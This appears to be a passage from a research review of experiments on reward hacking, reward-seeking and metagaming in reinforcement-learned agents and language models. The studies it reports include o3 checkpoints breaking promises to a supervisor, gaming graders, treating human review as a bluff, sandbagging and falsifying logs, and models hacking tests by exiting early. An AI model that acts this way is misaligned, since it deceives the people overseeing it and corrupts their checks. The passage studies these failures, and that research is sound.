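In one traffic task, the agent controls a car joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the reward measures the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merge and slow the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stop the car on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway keep their speed. The average speed rises, and so does the average journey time, because the stopped car never reaches its destination.

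For five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the true reward, and in four of those the drop was abrupt. The flawed and true rewards usually remained positively correlated, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have had little warning. Some of the true rewards are debatable. The larger insulin agents reduced patients' health risk but count as misaligned because their treatment cost more.

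Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing an unknown agent's choices with those of a small agent that people had judged acceptable, in the same situations. A large difference suggested a problem. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. On the pandemic task, one detector scored 88% and another scored 45%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that an agent differs from a trusted one, not whether the agent itself had detected any conflict between its reward and the intended values.

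Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of small puzzles with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers intended. In a boat-race puzzle, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a rewarded tile instead of going round the course. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating, and then continued.

This is weak evidence that the model recognised a conflict, because the prompt didn't describe the goal or the reward. The loop was also a poor way to earn reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the course as intended and averaged 24.07 in visible reward, compared with 9.43 for GPT-5-mini.

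Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models on the visible reward, which widened the gap between that reward and the hidden score. They attribute this to a lack of exploration, since the models were competent enough to find a locally rewarding strategy early and settled on it before discovering a safer one.

### A different task in the same situation

A language agent receives its goal in words, so an experimenter can change the goal without retraining the agent. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, did this in simulations of household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). They interrupted recorded attempts partway through and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The model could still see the earlier actions, the current situation and the available actions, and it could ask a question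 instead of acting. The table gives the share of responses in which it acted anyway.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

The models acted most often when the next step was obvious from the history, such as opening a closed safe after picking up a phone and walking to the safe. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the next step was obvious, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

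Some models wrote that the task was missing and carried on. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions, and a second model judged that all 920 actions depended on details of the missing task. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated the goal, assumed that the user wanted grey curtains because it had just selected grey, and bought them. GPT-5.6-Sol rarely mentioned the problem, but it usually returned only about a hundred characters of analysis, so this is weak evidence about whether it had detected the problem.

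Acting on "xxxx" by continuing the earlier actions may well be right, because those actions came from an attempt at a real task and are evidence of what the user wanted. The test shows that these models often don't ask for clarification, but it doesn't give them a new goal that conflicts with the old one.

In their other test, Liu and colleagues replaced the original task with a complete new one for which the next recorded action was wrong. For example, the recorded action might select a blue product when the new task requires a red one. They checked that the new task was still possible, then measured how often a model repeated the recorded action. They did this for 458 pairs of tasks, at several checkpoints during training.

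Most of the evidence comes from supervised training, in which models learned to imitate recorded attempts. Liu and colleagues trained seven models in each of the three environments, and repetition of the old action rose in 20 of the 21 cases. The largest rise was from 6.0% to 55.0%, for Ministral-8B in ALFWorld. This training used no reward, so the effect can occur without a faulty one.

The reinforcement-learning evidence comes from one small model, Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often it repeated the old action before training, after 800 steps of supervised training, and after a separate run of 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

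| Environment | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 1.4% | 21.1% | 12.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| WebShop | 10.0% | 8.6% | 34.8% |

Repetition rose in all three environments after reinforcement learning, though only slightly in ScienceWorld. The two methods used different amounts of training, so the table can't show which causes more repetition in general.

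Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can predict a recorded action either by checking what the task requires or by continuing a familiar sequence. Both methods work equally well when the task and the history agree, as they did throughout training. To separate the two, they changed the reinforcement learning to also make some unsuccessful responses less likely when the model was given a similar but different task. With this change, repetition in WebShop was 28.4% instead of 34.8%, and success on unfamiliar kinds of task improved in all three environments.

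Liu and colleagues tested whether a model would adapt if it first had to state the new task. They trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that began by restating the task, but repetition still rose during training. In one example, the new task was to put two phones in a safe. The model was standing at a drawer with one phone in its hand and could have gone to the safe. It correctly restated the task in its reasoning but then put the phone in the drawer, as in the original recording.

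This example comes from supervised training, so it isn't evidence about reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show that the model noticed a conflict. Training had taught it to begin by copying the task, and a model can copy a sentence about a safe without comparing it with the action it is about to take. A remark that the drawer was the wrong place would have been much better evidence. The model could also have corrected the mistake by taking the phone out again, but the test measures only the next action.

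### Tools that silently stop working

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, psychologists change the sorting rule without warning and see whether people keep using the old one. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts this test to language agents that use software tools. A scheduling assistant has three groups of tools for finding an open time slot. The groups do the same job under different names, but only one works at a time, and the others return a failure message.

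The working group changes after turn 15 of a conversation and can change again after turns 40 and 65. At these later points, Ye splits the conversation into copies. In one copy an earlier group starts working again, in another a group new to the conversation starts working, and in a third nothing changes. Comparing the copies separates the effect of a change from what the agent would have done anyway.

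The next table shows what happened after turn 40 when the working group was one that had never worked before.

| Model | Calls that went to the working group | Turns without any call to it | Turns completed successfully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 13% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40% | 34% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 17% | 39% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 23% | 57% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 made a quarter of its calls to the working group of tools but completed most of its turns, because it called several groups at once. It also called several groups at once when there was no change, and 52% of its calls then went to the working group. A low share therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent is stuck. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made a similar share of its calls to the working group but missed that group entirely in more than half of its turns.

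Ye's main accuracy score multiplies the shares from each period after a change, so an agent with shares of 50% in two periods scores 0.25. Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. Both could evidently use the failure messages to find the right tools, but didn't restrict themselves to those tools by default. The instruction helped MiMo-V2.5 (0.13 to 0.15) and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32) much less.

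These preferences for particular tools formed during a conversation, while the models' weights stayed fixed. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish states that depend on the text in a model's context from states that training has built into its weights. Only the first kind disappears when a new conversation starts. A rat's habit after 500 rewards is more like a change in the weights, so Ye's results don't show how hard it would be to undo behaviour learned through reinforcement.

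### When reinforcement learning teaches a model to switch

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a game in which the right moment to switch tools is known exactly. The agent has to open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works, so the key may still be the best tool to try again after one failure. In a changed world, only the hammer works.

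If a fraction $\nu$ of chests have changed, then after $k$ failures of the key the probability that this chest is one of them is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

Suppose the agent has one attempt left. The hammer will work with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so the agent should switch to the hammer once $\pi$ passes about 0.44. If 5% of chests have changed, one failure with the key raises $\pi$ to 21% and a second raises it to 57%. An ideal agent therefore tries the key twice and then uses the hammer.

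Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on nine million games in which the player chose the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$. The models learned to choose it with almost the same probability. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward for getting out of the room in time. The table shows how strongly the models favoured the hammer over the key when 5% of chests had changed.

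| Failures of the key | Probability that the chest has changed | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

Reinforcement learning made the models persist with the key more often after one failure, when persisting was right, and less often after two. The key earned most of the rewards in training, so one might have expected the models to persist with it more often in both cases.

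However, the models did not learn to switch from the key to the hammer when the original games rarely showed a timely switch. This was true in all 90 training runs where the player took the hammer in only 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, or less often. Training made switching even rarer, because the models almost never tried the hammer and kept earning rewards with the key.

This training, like DeepSeek's, compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. The agent has to switch and succeed in at least one attempt before training can favour switching.

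Suppose 5% of problems have a changed chest, and on these each attempt has a 2% chance of switching in time and winning. A run of 102,400 attempts in groups of four covers 25,600 problems, of which 1,280 have a changed chest. Each of those 1,280 groups has a 7.8% chance of including a win, so about 99 of them should include one. With groups of 256, the same number of attempts covers only 400 problems, of which 20 have a changed chest, and nearly all 20 groups should include a win. Both runs should produce about 102 winning attempts in total.

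This count of successful groups predicted which runs would learn to switch. Across 400 runs, half learned when the expected count was about 35, and nine in ten when it was about 80. Runs also tended to learn to switch on every rule or on none. In one set of 210 runs that tested nine rules like the one about keys and chests, 138 runs learned to switch on none of them and 53 on all nine. More training could also teach a rare switch. In a setting where no run had learned it, 15 of 20 did with four to eight times as much training.

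The figure of 35 applies only to this game and training method, and the largest model had 85 million parameters. The researchers also looked at a seven-billion-parameter model but could not run the full experiment because it didn't play whole games reliably. The mechanism probably applies more widely, since any method that learns only from its own attempts needs some of them to succeed. It would also fit the results for Qwen3-4B, whose training tasks gave it little reason to depart from what the history suggested, but nobody has tested this.

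### What a devaluation test would need

The designs differ in what the experimenter changes and in how the agent could find out.

| Test | What changes | Is the original outcome still worth having? | How the agent could find out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome devaluation in rats | The food becomes unpleasant | No | From illness and taste, away from the lever |
| CoinRun | The coin moves | Yes | By seeing the coin |
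| Task replacement | The user asks for something else | Not to this user | By reading the new task |
| Set-shifting | Different tools work | Yes | From failure messages during the test |
| Key and hammer | The key may no longer work | Yes | From failures during the game |

When a tool fails, the agent still has reason to want the outcome, and trying the tool again may be sensible. The same is true of a rat whose lever has been disconnected. An agent that keeps using a broken tool may therefore have misjudged its chances, and its behaviour doesn't show whether it would keep working for a worthless outcome. Failure messages also let an agent correct itself by trial and error, which the devaluation test prevents by withholding the food.

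A changed instruction is closer to devaluation, because the agent can learn that the old outcome is unwanted before it acts. But an agent that ignores the new instruction may have misread it or may never have connected its action with any outcome. Obeying the instruction doesn't show that the agent's trained behaviour depended on the outcome's value, because the agent may just be good at following instructions.

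To get closer to the rat experiment, a researcher could use reinforcement learning to teach a language agent two actions, each earning a different kind of token. The researcher would then make one token worthless in a setting where neither action is available, and afterwards offer both actions without showing their results. As a control, the researcher would make the other token worthless for an identical copy of the agent. The researcher would also ask each copy which token was still worth having. An agent that answered correctly but kept working for the worthless token would know that the token was worthless without acting on that knowledge. The rat studies have not managed to show this within a single animal.

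The token could be devalued by a message or by further training, and the two methods could well give different results. A message is simple, but it is another instruction, and Schulz and Scheuber warn that a language model may respond to a description in the way one would expect from its training text. Further training would store the change in the weights, but it might also disturb other behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which people learned to fear a face by receiving shocks, by watching someone else receive them or by being told about them. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, only those who had felt or watched the shocks reacted.

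## Experiments that change what a model believes is rewarded

A coding model that aims to please its users and one that aims to score well with its grader write the same code and earn the same reward as long as the grader rewards what users want. The two aims lead to different behaviour only if a model believes that the grader rewards something other than what the designers want.

In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published an experiment that uses training to change what a model believes is rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They count monitors and test graders as graders, along with those used in training.

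By this definition, the CoastRunners boat was not reward-seeking, since nothing suggests that it had an internal representation of a grader. *Physics of RL* describes an extreme case, a model that memorises a good action for every training environment and earns high reward with no concept of reward. Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking. According to a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a model might hack its reward by always marking difficult tests as skipped, without reasoning about the reward process, while a reward-seeker might earn its reward by honest work. The definition leaves open whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim.

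### Why the beliefs have to be opposed

The researchers changed the model's beliefs with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks written as though a claim were true. Stating the claim in the prompt would take much less work, but a model may disbelieve an odd claim there or recognise it as a test.

Changing one belief about what is rewarded is not enough to show that a model is seeking reward. Suppose the documents describe a grader that gives higher scores to list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) than to for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to raise its score, it may have inferred that users like them too, or it may be using them simply because the documents mentioned them.

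Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation requiring comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership cares about complying with EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please different parties all shifted by about the same amount, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

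The solution was to train two copies of the same model on opposite pairs of preferences. If $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the developer or another party, $f$ is one style and $\neg f$ is its alternative, the grader gap is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the first copy uses style $f$, after it has learned that the grader prefers $f$ and the other party prefers $\neg f$. The second copy has learned the reverse. The next table shows the gap for some idealised models, with users as the other party.

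| What determines the model's style | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops | Comprehensions when the grader wants loops and users want them | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The grader's preference | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| The users' preference | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| An old habit of writing comprehensions | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Whatever the documents bring to mind | 50% | 50% | 0 |

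For many comparisons, the researchers replace each rate with its log-odds, $\ln(R/(1-R))$, because a model that already uses a style 98% of the time can't use it much more often. On this scale, an increase from 98% to 99% is larger (0.70) than an increase from 50% to 60% (0.41).

### Documents and controls

The study sets the preferences of four parties against one another: an automated grader at OpenAI, the worldwide community of coding assistant users, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law. EU law is a control, since it has little relevance to a coding model's work. The preferences concern three style choices that don't affect whether a program is correct: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors or stops when one occurs.

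For each party and preference, the researchers wrote a description of a fictional world, and a language model expanded it into about 4,600 documents. Each copy trained on two of these collections, one for each party. The two had the same number of documents and almost the same length. The documents describe what the parties prefer but never show an AI system acting on those preferences, because a copy trained on such examples might just imitate them.

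Pairs without the grader provide another control. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, the gap between users and leadership should grow along with the grader gap.

To estimate the noise, the researchers repeated one setting five times with different samples of documents. The final rate of comprehensions stayed between 82% and 86%. This range somewhat understates the variation, since any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents.

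### Tests on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one version on examples of acting for the grader, one for users and one for leadership. On short Python tasks, every version favored the party it was trained to act for. The version trained to please the grader favored it over users by 81 points in its choice of comprehensions.

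The results for the version trained to please users were less convincing. On the other three coding tests, it slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to the version, not the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training to please users had been the least effective. That training still moved the gap towards users on all four tests. The change in a gap therefore seems more trustworthy than its absolute size, and a small positive gap is weak evidence that a model puts its grader first.

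A tougher check used two reward-hacking models from another organisation, Redwood Research, which had trained them with reinforcement learning to pass coding tasks by modifying the tests. The table gives the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions on short Python tasks.

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

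These figures fit Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly. The documents never mention the exploits the models had learned, and learning only to edit test files would not make a model change its list style to suit a grader, so the training evidently taught gpt-oss-120b something more general. The evidence for Kimi K2.5 is weaker. On one of the four tests, its gaps were smaller after the training or even negative, with wide uncertainty.

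### Broken promises in o3

The researchers mainly studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used four checkpoints taken during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. None of these is the o3 that OpenAI released, so their behaviour shows what this stage of training can produce, not how the released model behaves.

The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint and ran them on 14 coding tests. Averaged over the tests, every gap involving the grader increased from the early checkpoint to the late one, while the other gaps changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but doubtful on a set of longer programming exercises, where the estimated probability of any increase was between 60% and 81%. On a test that mixes coding with ethical dilemmas, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

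The researchers also wrote documents about honesty, because quotation marks matter little to anyone. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave the model a coding task that it could finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get access, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and broke it.

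| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before seeing any documents as it did after the first set, so that set did not make an honest model dishonest. The model's behavior changed much more when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. Even then, its honesty depended on who was asking for it, since it was siding with the grader over the leadership, who in that fictional world wanted the task finished.

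At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting level, probably because both discuss honesty at length. In a second test, where the model can falsify regulatory reports, the gap was likewise small early and large late. But the documents describe situations much like the promise test, so the result may not carry over to very different kinds of dishonesty.

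### Whether the model noticed a conflict

In one transcript, the late checkpoint represents the conflict between its reward and what the leadership wants, and acts in favour of the reward. Its reasoning includes the leadership's view that any broken commitment is a failure, then infers that the grader runs unit tests, which will fail if the model keeps its word. The model makes the promise and uses the tool anyway, calls this "explicit deception" in its reasoning, and doesn't tell the user.

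The researchers chose that transcript as an illustration, and it is probably not typical. In the coding-style experiments, the o3 checkpoints almost never mentioned anyone's preference except the grader's. In another chosen transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that graders like single quotes but not that the leadership likes double ones, and it writes single quotes. A model that recalls only one side's preference can't notice a conflict. The grader gap therefore shows whose preference guides the behaviour, but a large gap doesn't show that the model knew it was overriding anyone.

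Differences in recall may also explain part of the rise during training. On ten of the tests, among the answers with the longest reasoning, about 11% of the late checkpoint's answers mentioned the documents' claims, compared with about 1% of the early checkpoint's. But when the researchers asked directly, all the checkpoints recalled the claims about equally well. The rise also remained when Højmark and colleagues kept only answers that recalled a preference correctly, although this control is fragile because the filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tests.

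One could count thinking of the grader more readily as part of reward-seeking, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict what a model will do. But it isn't evidence that the model compared the grader's wishes with anyone else's.

### Doubts about the measurement

The researchers also tried the simpler method of stating the opposed preferences in the prompt, but the results did not show the same trend. Both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the early checkpoint had the larger gaps in two of the three places where the researchers put the statement. They think the late checkpoint reasoned more about being tested, which made its response less clear. It had also become worse at following instructions in general.

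The researchers' preference for the document method is partly circular, because they distrust the prompt results for lacking the expected rise, which is what the study set out to test. The models with known aims don't show which method is better either, because the prompt method also recovered preferences that the researchers had planted. A better reason to distrust the prompt method is that its results are unstable. When the statement was in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. With an added one-line label that hinted at a hidden purpose, it went against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

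The document method assumes that a model believes what it reads in training. Some of the claims are strange, such as a policy on quotation marks from OpenAI's executives, and a grader that checks style may be more plausible. When asked to rate the documents' realism, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower scores than the early one for every party, which is weak evidence against a growing bias. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers from all the models and found one that considered whether the implanted information might be fake, but the search could only find doubts that a model wrote down.

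Højmark and colleagues list further limits. The evidence for a rise comes from one training run, most of the tasks are short, and a model might follow some party they did not include, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. They also had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean that the model had not adopted the beliefs. The lack of safety training limits what the o3 results imply about released models, but released models can also lean towards the grader. OpenAI's ordinary released gpt-oss-120b already had an average gap of 33 points.

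### A reward hint against an instruction

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler experiment, in which the prompt contains both sides of the conflict. The model has to output a number, and the prompt includes a hint that an odd number will earn reward, although an odd answer goes against the instruction. The late checkpoint of the capabilities training gave odd answers more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3.

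The researchers then varied the prompt:

| Change | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Call the reward "score" or "grade" | The model followed the hint more as training went on |
| Call it "cost" or "loss" | The model did not follow the hint |
| Write the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read | The late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning and followed it |
| State that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted | The late checkpoint still sometimes followed it |
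| Announce that a certain percentage of answers must be checked | The model followed the hint somewhat less, but still did so when detection was almost certain |
| Announce that a human will review the reasoning behind any violation | The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint |

The results for "cost" and "loss" make it unlikely that the model simply obeys any conspicuous hint. The variant that calls the hint misaligned is the most relevant to detecting a conflict, because the model can read that the designers don't want an odd number and doesn't have to infer it. Under the threat of human review, the model sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff, so it had registered the rule and considered whether anyone would enforce it.

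The model may still have decided that the people who wrote such a strange prompt secretly wanted the odd number. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* warns against assuming that a model believes what the prompt tells it, and describes the model going back and forth between nearly every plausible reading. It also reports that the wording of the instructions had a large effect.

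The July study uses a separate version of this test, in which the user asks for an odd or an even number and a block of metadata describes a grader that rewards the opposite. In the example that Højmark and colleagues publish, the user wants an odd number, the grader rewards even ones, and a late checkpoint returns 4. An odd answer would have obeyed the user here, but in the original environment an odd answer follows the reward hint. The July version was one of five extra prompt-based tests. The early checkpoint looked more reward-seeking on two, the late one did on two others, and they tied on the fifth, so the rise in the original environment did not extend to the five tests as a whole.

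Readers of the original post disagreed about why the model cheated. One commenter argued that only a model that cares about reward on the current task would cheat so openly, since a model with a hidden long-term aim would not want to reveal its misbehaviour. Someone replied that such a model might correctly judge that being caught on a toy problem would not lead to serious retraining. The reply is persuasive, so the test can't identify the model's final aim. On either explanation, though, the model has to consider the reward.

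### Metagaming

Players of tabletop games metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) applies the word to models that reason about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario they are in. In one test, the late o3 checkpoint, which had instructions not to use code for intermediate steps, considered whether anyone could see its tool calls. In another, it tried to guess whether hidden tests would detect a workaround for a requirement.

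Metagaming and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may think about the grader and then do what the user wants, or may please the grader without thinking about it. A metagaming model can also be wrong. For instance, it may recognise a safety test but conclude that the test rewards obedience, when the right answer is to refuse.

Metagaming increased during o3's capabilities training in both capability and alignment tests. Statements by the model that it might be in an alignment test, a narrower kind of metagaming, rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in metagaming, because it also rose in a test where reasoning length barely changed. The incentive also mattered. Reasoning about being evaluated increased during training in a test where developers threaten to block a model's deployment if it scores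 too high, but not in a version where a low score blocks deployment.

More metagaming did not reliably come with worse behaviour. In a survey where models can hide their wish for power from a safety board, references to oversight became more common, but the rate of misaligned answers was about the same at the end as at the start. The next table compares the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released after further training, including safety training.

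| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% to 58.3% | Not reported |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row means that the model acquired better reasons or that it stopped writing its old ones down. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

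Successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout the part of the run that OpenAI studied, so attention to graders can increase even when training seldom rewards cheating. This fits Turner's account, since working out what a grader checks can also help a model complete tasks without cheating.

### Hacking with and without permission

Training can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with graders. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that models which learned to hack their coding tests then behaved badly in unrelated situations. The effect was weaker when the researchers told the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

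One could argue from this that the conflict affects training. The exploit and its reward are the same in both cases, and only the designers' permission differs. If the models later behave differently, whether the hack was permitted must have affected training.

A policy gradient can produce this effect because each update changes the probability of an action given the prompt. When the prompt permits hacking, a hack follows instructions, so rewarding it can strengthen compliance. Rewarding the same code can strengthen disobedience if the prompt prohibits hacking. This explanation requires the network to process the permission, but not to represent that its reward is faulty.

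A less interesting explanation is that the model learns to misbehave only when it sees the training prompt. Testing it without that prompt would then make it look better than it is. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as a partial remedy that can still generalise badly, and cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026) on misalignment that appears only when a particular context triggers it.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to reproduce the Anthropic results with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems. A model could pass these problems in three illegitimate ways, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests ran. In one setting, the researchers described the hacks in the prompt and asked the model not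 to use them. All four models still learned to use them in most runs.

The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the setting where models learned about the hacks from synthetic documents, the average misalignment rate of the runs that learned to hack ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test of whether a model would frame a colleague. One small model did so in 65% of cases in one run and 39% in another. A comparison model, trained the same way but with the hacks disabled, also became more misaligned, which makes the 65% harder to interpret.

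Golechha and colleagues then trained the small model six times, each time adding a different sentence, or none, to the prompt. The sentences ranged from a request to hack to a statement that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack in all six runs, fastest when asked to. Misalignment on two tests was highest "with inoculation prompts", but the researchers use that name for all six variants, so the result does not show whether permission to hack helped or hurt. They describe their result as less clear than Anthropic's. They also used a training penalty that seemed to reduce emergent misalignment in later runs, so there may have been little left for permission to prevent.

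That penalty discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point. In the few runs the researchers compared, models trained with it more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. Models trained without it reasoned openly about the hack and showed more misalignment elsewhere. This may mean that misbehaviour spreads when a model recognises the hack as a hack. The researchers suggest that the models trained with the penalty may simply have memorised the exploits.

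The replication also showed that training on synthetic documents can change more than a model's beliefs. In two of the four models, documents describing reward hacks increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning took place, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. Those documents were about cheating, whereas the ones in the July study were about coding style. Højmark and colleagues assume that their training changed only the models' beliefs, but they did not compare the models broadly before and after it.

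The inference from inoculation is still plausible for Anthropic's models but unconfirmed for open ones. A stronger test would train several copies with permission to hack and several with a prohibition, keeping the rate of rewarded hacks equal, then test every copy with each prompt and with neither. If the two groups behaved the same when given the same prompt, the models would only have learned when to misbehave. If the copies trained under a prohibition behaved worse in every condition, the prohibition itself would have affected what they learned. Even that result would not show that a model could recognise an unwanted hack without being told the rules.

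## Evidence from inside the network

If two models write the same code but only one recognises it as an unwanted hack, they should differ internally. Researchers look for such differences in the models' activations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a list of thousands of numbers, called the layer's activation. Unlike the weights, activations change with the text the model is processing.

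### Probes and steering

A linear probe measures how strongly an activation $h$ points in a chosen direction. To find a direction for a concept such as grading, a researcher can record activations on prompts that mention it and on matched prompts that don't, then subtract the averages:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

If an activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, the direction would be the difference, (2, 0), and the probe's score would depend only on the first number. A high score shows that the activation contains something associated with grading, but not that the model believes anyone is grading it, because a user's essay about exams could also produce a high score.

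Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. While the model is running, the researcher adds some of the direction to its activations:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

At $\alpha = -0.25$, this subtracts a vector a quarter as long as the activation. A large enough change to the activation in almost any direction can disrupt a network, so a steering experiment needs a comparison with unrelated directions.

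### Turning activations into text

Probes find only what researchers thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that doesn't need a concept in advance. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error

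$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ is the reconstructed activation. The autoencoders for Anthropic's Claude models recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, and its reward is the accuracy of the reconstruction. Its designers want a true and readable description, so this reward is itself a proxy for the intended values. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training both parts on summaries written by another model.

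The descriptions still include invented details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and that further training did not make them rarer. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several tokens.

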